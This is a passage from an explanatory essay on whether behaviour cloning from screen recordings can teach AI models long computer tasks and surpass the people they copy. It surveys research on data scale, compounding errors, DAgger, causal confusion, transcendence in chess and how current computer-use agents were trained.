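Yue and colleagues also found that clones are sensitive to differences no person would notice. Their models did well on recorded play but poorly in live games, partly because the recordings had gone through video compression and the live images had not. They had also used one program to shrink the images in training and another in play, though the results looked identical to the eye. Making the two match exactly helped. Similarly, Standard Intelligence had to keep delays on its test machines very short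 because FDM-1 had been trained without lag.

### Scale and transfer

The amounts of data in these experiments differ enormously, and no two experiments share a test.

| System | Hours of recordings | Starting model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's web agent | 6,300 | none | 104 short browser tasks | about 0.3 by cloning; human average with reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI's Minecraft model | 70,000 | none | making items in Minecraft | 0.19 crafting tables an hour by cloning; diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games with reinforcement learning |
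| VideoAgentTrek | about 7,400 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 369 desktop tasks | 15.8%, against 9.3% without the videos |
| Yue and colleagues' game player | 8,300 | an image encoder | parts of four commercial games | judges preferred the largest model |
| FDM-1 | part of 11 million | none | six component skills | improved with more training |
| Photon-1 | 160,000 | none | unreleased test of computer use | beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, after reinforcement learning |

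Within single experiments, more data nearly always helped, though comparing the rows reveals little about scale. DeepMind got no significant benefit from a thousandth of its demonstrations, about six hours' worth, but performance was still rising when it used them all. OpenAI's clones made no crafting tables until they were trained on more than 5,000 hours of video, and they made stone tools only with the full 70,000 hours and some fine-tuning. The model trained on the full set was also about seven times larger than the others, so the extra data may not fully explain that last improvement. For VideoAgentTrek, the first half of the video raised the success rate by 4 percentage points and the second half by 2.4.

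There is less evidence on whether these models can apply what they learn to other tasks and operating systems, but it is encouraging. DeepMind's agent needed fewer attempts to learn each task when it trained on all 104 together than when it trained on one at a time, so some of what it learned applied to several tasks. VideoAgentTrek's training videos showed mainly Windows, macOS and websites, but training on them improved the model's results on Ubuntu.

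Skills may even carry over to tasks other than computer work. With less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 learned to steer a car around a block in San Francisco using the arrow keys, and it predicted the driver's key presses better than a similar model that had only the video encoder. Induction Labs fine-tuned Photon-1 to predict the motion of billiard balls. Its average error was 0.47, compared with 1.44 for the same design without the video pretraining and 1.15 for a language model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. This suggests that pretraining on screen video taught Photon-1 something general about how images change, although predicting billiard balls is very different from learning one profession by watching another.

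The case for premise 4 remains weakest on long tasks. The DeepMind demonstrations lasted seconds. Among tasks that models in these experiments did through cloning alone and that have a reported human time, the longest is making stone tools in Minecraft, which takes a person 2.3 minutes. OpenAI needed reinforcement learning to progress from that to a 20-minute task.

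## Hidden reasoning and accumulating errors in copied behaviour

There are three main theoretical reasons to doubt premise 4, that a model trained on enough recordings would act competently on long tasks as well as short ones. First, recordings show what people did but not why. Second, small errors can lead a model into situations that no demonstrator met. Third, a model may mistake something that merely accompanies an action for its cause, or treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

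### Reasons that leave no trace

An analyst looks at a sales forecast for ten minutes and then changes one cell, lowering next year's growth from 8% to 5%. At 30 frames a second, a recording of this contains 18,000 nearly identical frames and a few key presses. The analyst may have noticed that two large customers' contracts end in March, remembered a similar forecast that went wrong, or heard at lunch that a competitor is cutting its prices. Each reason would call for something different in the next forecast, but the recording doesn't show which one led to the change.

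In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggest that many demanding tasks depend on intuition, planning and other mental processes that people's actions reflect poorly. They call this the problem of "cognitive imitation". For example, someone might solve a problem by noticing that it resembles one in an unrelated field, and a model would struggle to learn that from the person's actions alone.

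How serious this is depends on whether the information behind the decision was on the screen. If the contract dates are in the workbook, the model has what it needs and could in principle learn to get from the dates to the new growth rate without seeing the steps in between. GPT-3 learned some arithmetic this way but struggled when a problem combined several operations, so long chains of unseen steps may be hard to learn. The conversation at lunch is a worse problem because, like the phone call behind the saleswoman's discount, it never appears on the screen.

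One reply is that language pretraining has already exposed a model to many analysts' explanations of their forecasts. The model then only has to recognise a case where an expiring contract matters, rather than discover from clicks that such contracts can matter. This reply helps the weaker version of the argument, in which recordings teach an existing model to operate software, much more than the stronger version.

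Another reply is to include the reasoning in the data. Leike and colleagues describe training a model on reasoning that experts write out, including steps they would normally take silently. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops store them. The analyst could also list the expiring contracts, estimate the chance that each customer renews, and work out the effect on growth. But writing out reasoning takes experts' time, and people don't always know why they did something.

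A cheaper method is to have a language model write the reasons afterwards, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-5 for their tutorial videos. But a model that has been shown what the analyst did can produce a plausible reason for almost any edit. A wrong reason may do no harm if it leads to the same edits as the real one, but it will sometimes lead to different edits.

### Inferring reasons from what people do next

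One way to test an inferred reason is to see whether it helps predict the person's later actions. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) built LongNAP, a system that learns this way. It uses the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as Lu and colleagues' agent. The data were screenshots taken by 20 people's phones over four weeks in 2021, covering about 1,800 hours of use. Another model turned the screenshots into 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

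LongNAP sees a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next 8:

1. It writes a brief guess about what the person is doing, and uses it to search a memory of past observations and its own past reasoning.
2. It writes a second piece of reasoning that takes account of what it found, and then makes its prediction.
3. A separate language model compares the prediction with what the person did and scores the similarity from 0 to 1.
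4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring reasoning more likely, and the reasoning behind the best of four attempts goes into the memory.

In one illustration, a researcher has just received reviews of a paper. LongNAP's memory includes notes that this person puts off writing, prefers the messaging app Slack and tends to share out work. It predicts that the researcher will look at the experiment log and then message the co-authors. Nobody has to label the researcher's reasons, because the prediction can be checked against what the researcher does next.

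Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate version for each person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. These are the average scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen without further training | 0.18 |
| Qwen fine-tuned to imitate the person's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, given relevant examples from the person's past | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

Ordinary imitation hardly improved on the untrained model, whereas LongNAP scored about twice as high. In a test on five of the people, LongNAP's score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 without the written reasoning and to 0.32 without the memory search. So recordings do contain some information about people's reasons, and a model can learn to use it.

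The predictions were still usually wrong. Only 17% scored at least 0.5, which roughly means getting the main actions right but not all the details. This rose to 26% for the 10% of cases in which LongNAP was most confident. LongNAP did well for someone who used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, scoring 0.46, but Gemini scored 0.42 for the same person without special training. On people whose data it had not trained on, LongNAP beat Gemini by only 13%.

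Shaikh and colleagues also leave open whether LongNAP's reasoning is accurate. A false explanation can predict well if it is correlated with the true one. Knowing that someone procrastinates helps predict what they will do, but doesn't show how to do their job. LongNAP also predicts descriptions of phone use rather than carrying out tasks. It is better evidence that models can infer habits and intentions than that they can recover an analyst's reasons for changing a forecast.

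### How errors accumulate

Even a clone that understood every decision would sometimes click in the wrong place. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing T steps is then pᵀ:

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

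If an hour of office work takes about 2,500 key presses and clicks, a clone that is 99.9% reliable on each one would get through the hour without an error only 8% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would let it complete tasks about ten times as long, which is one reason measured time horizons can grow quickly.

A clone also faces *distribution shift*, meaning that it encounters situations in use that differ from those in its training data. For example, if a bookkeeper never opens the wrong ledger, the training data won't show what to do after that mistake. A model that opens the wrong ledger is then more likely to get its next action wrong, which may lead to a situation even less like those in its training data.

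Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how much this could cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result, which one can derive as follows:

1. A task has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0, if it goes well, and 1, if it goes completely wrong.
2. In the situations the demonstrator meets, the clone chooses a different action with probability εₜ at step t. The average of these probabilities is ε, so they add up to Tε.
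3. Until its first error, the clone is in the same situations as the demonstrator. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
4. In the worst case, every step from then on goes wrong, which costs at most T.
5. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

If J is the expected total cost of a task, this gives:

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

For a clone that errs once in 10,000 steps, the limit on the extra loss in performance is 1 for a task of 100 steps and 100 for a task of 1,000 steps. Making the task ten times longer raises the limit a hundredfold. If errors never led to more errors, the extra loss would be only 0.01 and 0.1. Researchers have constructed problems in which the loss does grow with the square of the task's length, so the limit isn't just a loose estimate.

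### Recovering from errors

These calculations are too pessimistic for much computer work, because people can undo many mistakes. Suppose the 99% reliable clone notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm. Then only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, and the clone's success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repaired 99 out of 100 errors, the success rate would be 99%.

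Ross and colleagues give a more general version of this:

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the demonstrator took over immediately. For a typing mistake, u might be one or two steps' worth of cost, and the total then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. For a payment to the wrong supplier, u could be as large as T, and the total could again grow with the square of the task's length.

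But in this formula, ε is instead the clone's error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, including those that follow its own errors. An undo button therefore helps only if the clone has learned when to press it.

Ross and colleagues tested this with two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a clone of a human player kept falling off, and adding more laps by the same player didn't help because the laps were so similar. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from a distance. Its clone often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where the program had never been.

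Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat.

After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. DAgger also took Mario much further than ordinary cloning did. DAgger helped less in a test of reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where ordinary cloning identified 83.6% of letters and DAgger 85.5%. An earlier mistake matters less in that task because the model still gets a clear image of the next letter.

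DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions about the clone's mistakes, so a fixed collection of recordings isn't enough. A company could get some of those answers by letting agents work while employees correct them, much as Andrew Bosworth planned at Meta. Each correction shows what a person would do in a situation the agent created.

Ordinary recordings may also teach recovery better than Ross and colleagues' games did, because people often mistype words, open the wrong file and press undo. But tutorial makers can edit out their mistakes, and developers may discard failed demonstrations, as DeepMind did. A clone can also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as clicking repeatedly on a blank part of the screen, so few recordings show how to recover from them.

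### When cloning avoids the penalty

More recent theory is kinder to cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the number of recordings a clone needs doesn't have to grow with the square of the task's length. Their strongest result holds under four conditions:

- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, as it does for language models.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step.
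- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- Some setting of the parameters would reproduce the expert exactly.

The expected reward that the clone loses compared with the expert is then at most

8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a task can give, n is the number of complete recordings, |Π| is the number of different policies the model could learn, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear. If a task is simply done or not done, R is 1 and a longer task needs no more recordings than a short one. If each step earns its own reward, R grows with the length, so the loss grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

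If a model could learn a million different policies and δ is 5%, then with 1,400 recordings the clone's success rate would be at most about 10 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. A real neural network can learn far more than a million policies, so the number of recordings needed in practice would be very different.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Ross and Bagnell start from an average error per step, while Foster and colleagues consider the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a task. The logarithmic loss helps control that chance because its sum over a recording measures the probability the model assigns to the entire sequence of actions. A clone that is only 99% reliable per step will still fail most tasks of 100 steps if it cannot recover.

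People are unlikely to meet the condition of always doing the same thing in the same situation. One bookkeeper may open the invoices before the bank statement on Monday and after it on Tuesday, and a large collection contains recordings of thousands of bookkeepers. The floor in Yue and colleagues' formula suggests that their game players varied too. When the expert's behaviour varies, Foster and colleagues' guarantee weakens, and halving the clone's shortfall can take four times as many recordings. If each step also earns its own reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, and in the worst case DAgger does no better.

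The guarantee can also weaken if no setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly, because small mismatches may again do more harm on longer tasks. Foster and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by training neural networks to imitate other neural networks of the same design. Performance did not get worse with task length for a walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings of brackets required a more complicated expert. Much office work is probably more like the bracket task, since a month's accounts involve more kinds of decision than one invoice.

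### Mistaking correlation for cause

Causal confusion could affect office work as well as games. When someone saves a document, a program may show the word "Saving", and a model could learn to press the save button only when that word is already on the screen. It would predict recordings well but might never save anything itself. The brake-light example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the same problem.

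Giving a clone more information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues trained clones to play the video game Pong and showed some of them the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. Those clones predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving study that compared a model given the car's past path with one that wasn't. The model with the history predicted the recorded driving better, but it covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

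An agent using a computer needs the history of its actions to keep track of which invoices it has already paid, but a clone that can see this history may just repeat its previous actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and tries to solve it using recordings alone.

Other remedies use extra information. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work from any subset of its inputs. They then tried different subsets in the game, or asked an expert about the situations where different subsets led to the most conflicting actions, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of people's gaze to discourage clones from relying on the wrong parts of the image. Eye tracking could also help with the analyst's forecast, by showing whether the analyst spent the ten minutes looking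 at contract dates or last year's sales, but ordinary screen recordings don't include it. Scale may help too, as it did somewhat for Yue and colleagues' clones.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A related problem arises when the demonstrator has information that the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. Something similar could happen in customer service.

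A customer phones to cancel one of two orders. The clerk hears which one, opens it and cancels it, but the recording shows only the screen. Across thousands of recordings, clerks almost always open the right order. So when a recording shows a clerk opening order 1, a model can reasonably infer that the customer meant order 1.

The model then takes the clerk's place, still without access to the call. It has no information about which order the customer meant, so it opens one at random, say order 1. Its history now matches the recordings in which the customer did mean order 1, so it cancels that order with complete confidence, and half the time the order it cancels is the wrong one.

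If the clerks in the recordings never make a mistake, the two inferences are:

P(customer meant 1 | clerk opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

P(customer meant 1 | do(open 1)) = ½

The "do" marks an action that the model chose for itself. The clerk's choice is evidence about the customer because it depended on what the customer said, which the model's choice did not. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when a model treats its own choice as evidence about the customer. A model that avoided this mistake would still be unsure after opening the order, and might look for an email from the customer or ask before cancelling anything.

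They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, of which one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best settled on the right one in only one of the three runs shown. In another run, it played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. An imitator that learned only from the payouts was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs. Six runs are only an illustration of how an imitator can keep repeating an early guess.

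More recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because they would only confirm that clerks open the right order. Distribution shift is different, because it would stop mattering if the clone predicted the expert perfectly. Ortega and colleagues' solution resembles DAgger. The model acts, and an expert who knows what the customer said shows which order they would have opened. After enough cases in which the model opened order 1 and the expert wanted order 2, the model learns that its own choice isn't evidence of what the customer said. In 2021, they considered it an open problem how to do this in general from recordings alone.

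The simplest reply is to give the model the missing information. If a support ticket on the screen names the order, the model does not have to guess it. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible in the many settings where observations are this informative. Recording the clerk's calls would also help, provided the model received call audio when it did the job.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, gives a more general theoretical answer. He describes an ideal imitator that considers every pattern a computer program could generate, favours the simpler ones, and updates its beliefs only on how the world responds to its actions. He proves that it would make only a finite number of substantial departures from the behaviour it should copy. That number could still be large, and no real computer could consider every such program. The proof also concerns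 an imitator that sometimes sees the right continuation and sometimes has to supply it, which is closer to an apprenticeship than to training once on a fixed set of recordings.

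## Whether an imitator can outperform the people it copies

Premise 5 of the argument is that ability copied from skilled people is enough to outperform most people. A common objection is that even a perfect imitator can do only as well as its source. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this claim. They imagine a model with unlimited data from k people, each equally likely to have handled any given case. A perfect imitator takes each action with a probability that is the average of the k people's probabilities, so its expected score is an average too:

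R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

Here Rᵢ is person i's average score. If three clerks resolve 60%, 70% and 80% of the complaints they handle, a model that copies all three will resolve 70%, more than the worst clerk and less than the best.

A real clone may fall short of this ceiling, for instance because of what Leike and colleagues call cognitive imitation. But the forecast could come true even if no imitator exceeded the ceiling.

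### How much skill the forecast needs

Suppose there are 100 specialised fields, 2% of people work in each, and a system matches the median practitioner in all of them. In any one field, it outperforms the 98% of people who don't work there and half of those who do, or 99% of everyone. It needs only knowledge that many practitioners already have. On the MMLU exam questions, a system that matched the experts would beat people without specialist training by about 55 points.

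This advantage disappears for work that almost everyone does, such as answering email, where a copy of the median practitioner would outperform only about half of people. Such tasks take up many working hours, so it matters whether an imitator can do at least slightly better than the people it copies.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four standards that people might have in mind when they call a computer superhuman:

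| Standard | The computer's error is no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average of everyone's errors |
| Medium | the error of everyone's average answer |
| Strong | the error of the best single person |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever does best on each question |

The forecast requires imitators to meet roughly the weak standard. Cunningham thinks they can easily meet the first three standards by making fewer random mistakes and combining different people's expertise. He considers it an open question whether they can meet the super-strong standard.

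### Averaging out mistakes

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right more often:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With eleven such judges, the majority is right 92% of the time. A model that has learned from many people can similarly follow the majority if a setting called *temperature* is lowered. In the usual formula, the model takes action a with a probability proportional to p(a)^(1/τ), where p(a) is the probability it learned and τ is the temperature. Suppose half of clerks would give a certain customer a refund, 30% would offer credit and 20% would refuse. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions. At 0.1, it gives a refund 99% of the time.

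The model is then no longer a faithful imitator, so the ceiling doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature will outperform every person it copies if and only if choosing the most popular action in each case scores better, on average, than the best person does. A model can even outperform a single demonstrator this way. If a bookkeeper knows the right entry but mistypes one in twenty at random, a model that always chooses the most likely entry will avoid the typing errors.

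Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess, using games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained one model only on games by players with ratings up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300 and a third on players up to 1,500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. The researchers gave the models neither a view of the board nor the rules. To measure the models' strength, they had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

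At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1,500, well above any player they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform those players. The third model did not outperform the players it had learned from at any temperature. The gain fell from more than 400 points to about 200 and then to nothing as the players being copied got better.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games by the first model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the researchers' explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. After about the fifteenth move nearly every game is unique, so the model has to recognise similar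 positions because it can't count what other players did in the same one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1,500 does not play like one rated 2,000 who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1,000 does play like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes. They found that stronger players' moves varied less, but they could measure this only in positions that occur often, mostly in openings and endgames. With only three models, the explanation remains tentative. If it is right, averaging ordinary bookkeepers might produce one who rarely makes mistakes, but a developer can't rely on averaging good bookkeepers to produce an excellent one.

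An imitator can learn the right answer even when most of the people it copies are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and created artificial experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 of these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. If 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 are split among dozens of wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

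### Combining what different people know

An imitator can also learn accounting from accountants and law from lawyers. In a second experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each artificial expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Office recordings should meet this condition fairly well, because employers usually assign tasks to people who know how to do them.

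Cunningham's model shows how this can produce answers that no single person knows. Each question has features coded as +1 or −1, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them:

answer = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

The main assumptions are these:

- Nobody knows the weights w. Each person has seen the correct answers to a few questions, too few to work out every weight.
- People write down questions and answers, and the computer learns to predict what they wrote.
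- The people and the computer start with the same expectations, and they split the credit evenly between effects they can't tell apart.

Cunningham works through a case with two people, illustrated here with invented numbers. Anna and Ben handle insurance claims. Anna has seen only claims with missing forms, which take 15 days if they are foreign and 9 if they are domestic. Ben has seen only foreign claims, which take 15 days with missing forms and 11 with complete ones. Neither has seen a domestic claim with complete forms, but Anna knows that being domestic saves 6 days, and Ben knows that complete forms save 4. A computer that has learned from both can work out that such a claim will take 15 − 6 − 4 = 5 days.

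The result depends on Anna and Ben recording only what they have seen. Suppose Ben also guesses how long a domestic claim with missing forms takes. His foreign claims averaged 13 days, and he can't tell how much of that is because they were foreign, so he attributes 6.5 days to the basic work and 6.5 to their being foreign. For a domestic claim he subtracts the second 6.5 instead of adding it, then adds 2 days for the missing forms, which gives 6.5 − 6.5 + 2 = 2 days. Anna knows the answer is 9. Cunningham conjectures that if both write down answers to every question, the computer will learn the average of their beliefs. It would then answer 5.5 days and do worse than Anna at her own speciality.

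The computer also does worse if people record only part of their experience. In the model, these people will outperform the computer, on average, on questions outside the recorded part. For example, a recording of Anna's screen might leave out her phone calls with foreign hospitals.

Combining facts is harder for real models than the insurance example suggests. Abreu and colleagues tested questions that required one fact from each of two experts, such as the capital of the country where a fictional person was born. Their model had learned nearly all the individual facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, while simple guessing strategies got about 20%. When it could write down the intermediate step (here, the country), it answered more than 60% correctly. A clone that goes straight from the screen to the next click, as FDM-1 does, would not have this help.

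Cunningham suggests two other ways an imitator could outperform the people it copies. First, it could notice patterns that people have missed. A model trained on centuries of astronomical records might predict where Venus will be better than the astronomers who wrote them, but the user might have to ask it to continue a record of observations, since a direct question would produce an astronomer's answer. Cunningham found no clear case of a language model outperforming people this way. Second, it could use knowledge that people have but can't put into words. Many people can recognise a persuasive advertisement without being able to write one, so a computer that had learned to predict their reactions could search for an advertisement they would rate highly.

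### Whether predicting people is harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) makes another argument against the ceiling claim in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A language model has to predict what people write, which can take more ability than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes after reading the product, a model has to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, a scientist can copy an experiment's results from an instrument, but a model would have to understand the experiment well enough to predict them.

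Yudkowsky adds that a model may have to predict in an instant what a person took hours to write. This also applies to recordings of computer use. An accountant might spend an hour on paper working out a tax bill and then type "14382". To predict those digits from what is on the screen, a model would have to do the hour's work between one frame and the next. Yudkowsky also argues that human mistakes don't impose a limit, because someone who can predict exactly which mistakes another person will make isn't necessarily prone to them. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* likewise argues that imitators aren't limited to human performance.

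The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agreed in a comment that the task has no human ceiling, but said this reveals very little about what a model will learn. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, but they don't learn to do it. A model with limited capacity will use it where it improves predictions most for the capacity used. In the accountant's case, it may learn only that a five-digit number is coming. Kulveit thinks the easiest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the process that caused them. He also noted that human brains learn partly by predicting what they will sense next. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same comparison.

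Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than people. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models approached that limit, so it matters how weaker models make their predictions. A model might become more capable because that helps it predict people, or because it copies the steps people take when they reason. He suggested asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same question. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

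Christiano also described a game of rock paper scissors in which players see an encrypted copy of their opponent's move before choosing their own. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random. So the difficulty of predicting people perfectly is not evidence that an imperfect predictor is clever.

A commenter called titotal argued that a future GPT trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human champion and would lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish. Tom Shlomi answered that written records often give the outcome first, so if each game in the training data began with the name of the winner, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level after a user typed that white was going to win.

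Developers could try this with recordings by labelling each support session with whether the customer's problem was solved, then asking the model to continue a successful session. This would make the model a better technician only to the extent that the recorded technicians' actions caused the successes. Some sessions go well because the problem was easy, just as some chess players win because their opponent blunders, and a model can't make its next customer's problem easier by predicting an easy one.

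The results of Zhang and colleagues partly support both sides. Their models surpassed the people they copied, which contradicts the simplest form of the ceiling claim. But the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 was still likely to lose more games than it won against Stockfish at level 1.

### Speed, copies and tools

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that developers could keep AI at a human level by training it only to imitate people. One reason is that language models learn from almost everything people have written, not from one person. They also list advantages an imitator would have as a computer. It could plan with more knowledge than any individual has, carry out its plans faster, and write and run its own software. Millions of copies could work together, exchanging information much faster than people can speak or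 write.

If a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem, three independent attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. But the extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the successful one, such as a program that checks whether a spreadsheet balances. Without such a check, copies of a model are less useful than a group of people, because the copies have the same parameters and tend to make the same mistakes. At a temperature near zero, a thousand copies given the same screenshot will nearly always click in the same place.

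Bengio and colleagues illustrate a computer's power to search with AlphaGo, which could examine far more continuations of a game than a person can. That ability came from a specialised algorithm, not from watching people search. Speed and the ability to be copied don't depend on imitation either, since a program trained any other way would have them too. These advantages make it more likely that computers will outperform people once they reach human level, but they aren't evidence that imitation will get computers to that level.

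### The case for a ceiling

Averaging people's answers removes only the mistakes they don't share. Suppose all judges share a misconception that makes them wrong about a quarter of cases, and each is independently right 93% of the time about the rest. Each judge is right about 70% of the time, but a majority vote can't be right more than 75% of the time, however many judges there are. Where people are usually wrong, a majority vote is wrong even more often than a single person. If each judge is independently right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time.

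Shared mistakes are common in offices. If one supervisor trains everyone in a department to book software subscriptions under the wrong heading, their recordings will agree, and a model trained on them will confidently learn the wrong heading. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with text, where a model learns what people write, which may be false. Telling it to make only true statements doesn't fully solve this, because some people who promise to tell the truth are lying or mistaken. Cunningham adds that the people who write most about a subject can be the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as facts.

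Recordings of ordinary work also contain a lot of mediocre work. Novices may be overrepresented, because they are slower. If an experienced clerk takes 10 minutes to process a claim and a new one takes 30, and both handle the same number of claims, three-quarters of the recorded time shows the new clerk. Training that gives every moment equal weight will give the new clerk's habits three times as much weight as the experienced clerk's.

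A low temperature could make this worse by removing rare good ideas along with rare mistakes. Suppose one analyst in 20 writes a short script that finishes a report in a minute, while the other 19 spend an hour copying and pasting. A model that always does what most analysts do will copy and paste. If each recording were labelled with the person who made it, as the 2023 forum writer proposed, the model could imitate the analyst who wrote the script, but only if someone knew which analyst to copy. The objection is less serious for the literal forecast, because an average practitioner still does better work than most adults could.

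The hardest limit is that recordings can't show a discovery nobody has made. Zhang and colleagues warn that their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues write that their account of how imitators surpass their sources doesn't cover "skill discovery".

*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) reports a case of this problem in robotics. People remotely controlled robots in three delicate tasks, such as carrying a plate of small tomatoes without spilling any. They succeeded at most once in ten attempts, so there were almost no successful attempts for a robot to imitate. The researchers then had an AI write software that blocked or adjusted risky movements, and revise it after studying the operators' failures. With this help, people succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. Robots trained on the resulting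 recordings succeeded in 60% to 70%, with the same software still correcting their movements.

The robots outperformed unaided operators, but only because the software had first made successful demonstrations possible. Where nobody can produce such demonstrations, reinforcement learning is another way to outperform people.

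## How the leading computer-using systems were trained

According to the argument from imitation, a model would learn office work from recordings much as GPT-3 learned from text. Several developers have published how they trained computer-use agents, and their methods only partly match this prediction. They take a model pretrained on text and images, fine-tune it on demonstrations, and then improve it by reinforcement learning, often in copies of real software. The early stages resemble the weaker version of the argument, but the developers use few recordings, many of them produced by AI models, and the last stage isn't imitation.

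### From demonstrations to practice

Pretraining on text and images doesn't by itself enable a model to finish tasks on a computer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed only 5.0% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, raised this to 45.0% with further training that included demonstrations.

Their team, based mainly at the University of Hong Kong and the company Moonshot AI, recruited people to record tasks on their own computers, and released 22,625 of the recordings. The recordings average 18.6 steps, counting a typed phrase or a drag as one step, for a total of about 420,000. Just before a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a model trained on images from that moment could learn to click wherever the pointer is. To prevent this, the team paired each click with an image of the screen from before the pointer began to move.

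A model fine-tuned only on the actions in about 27,000 recordings, including some that the team kept private, completed just 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The team then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for every step and point out the annotators' mistakes. With this reasoning, some other changes and a similar number of recordings, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 18.5%. The larger model that scored 45.0% was trained without reinforcement learning, so its score is a good result for imitation. However, its training data also included 8,000 runs by an agent built on OpenAI's o3, so it was imitating AI models as well as people.

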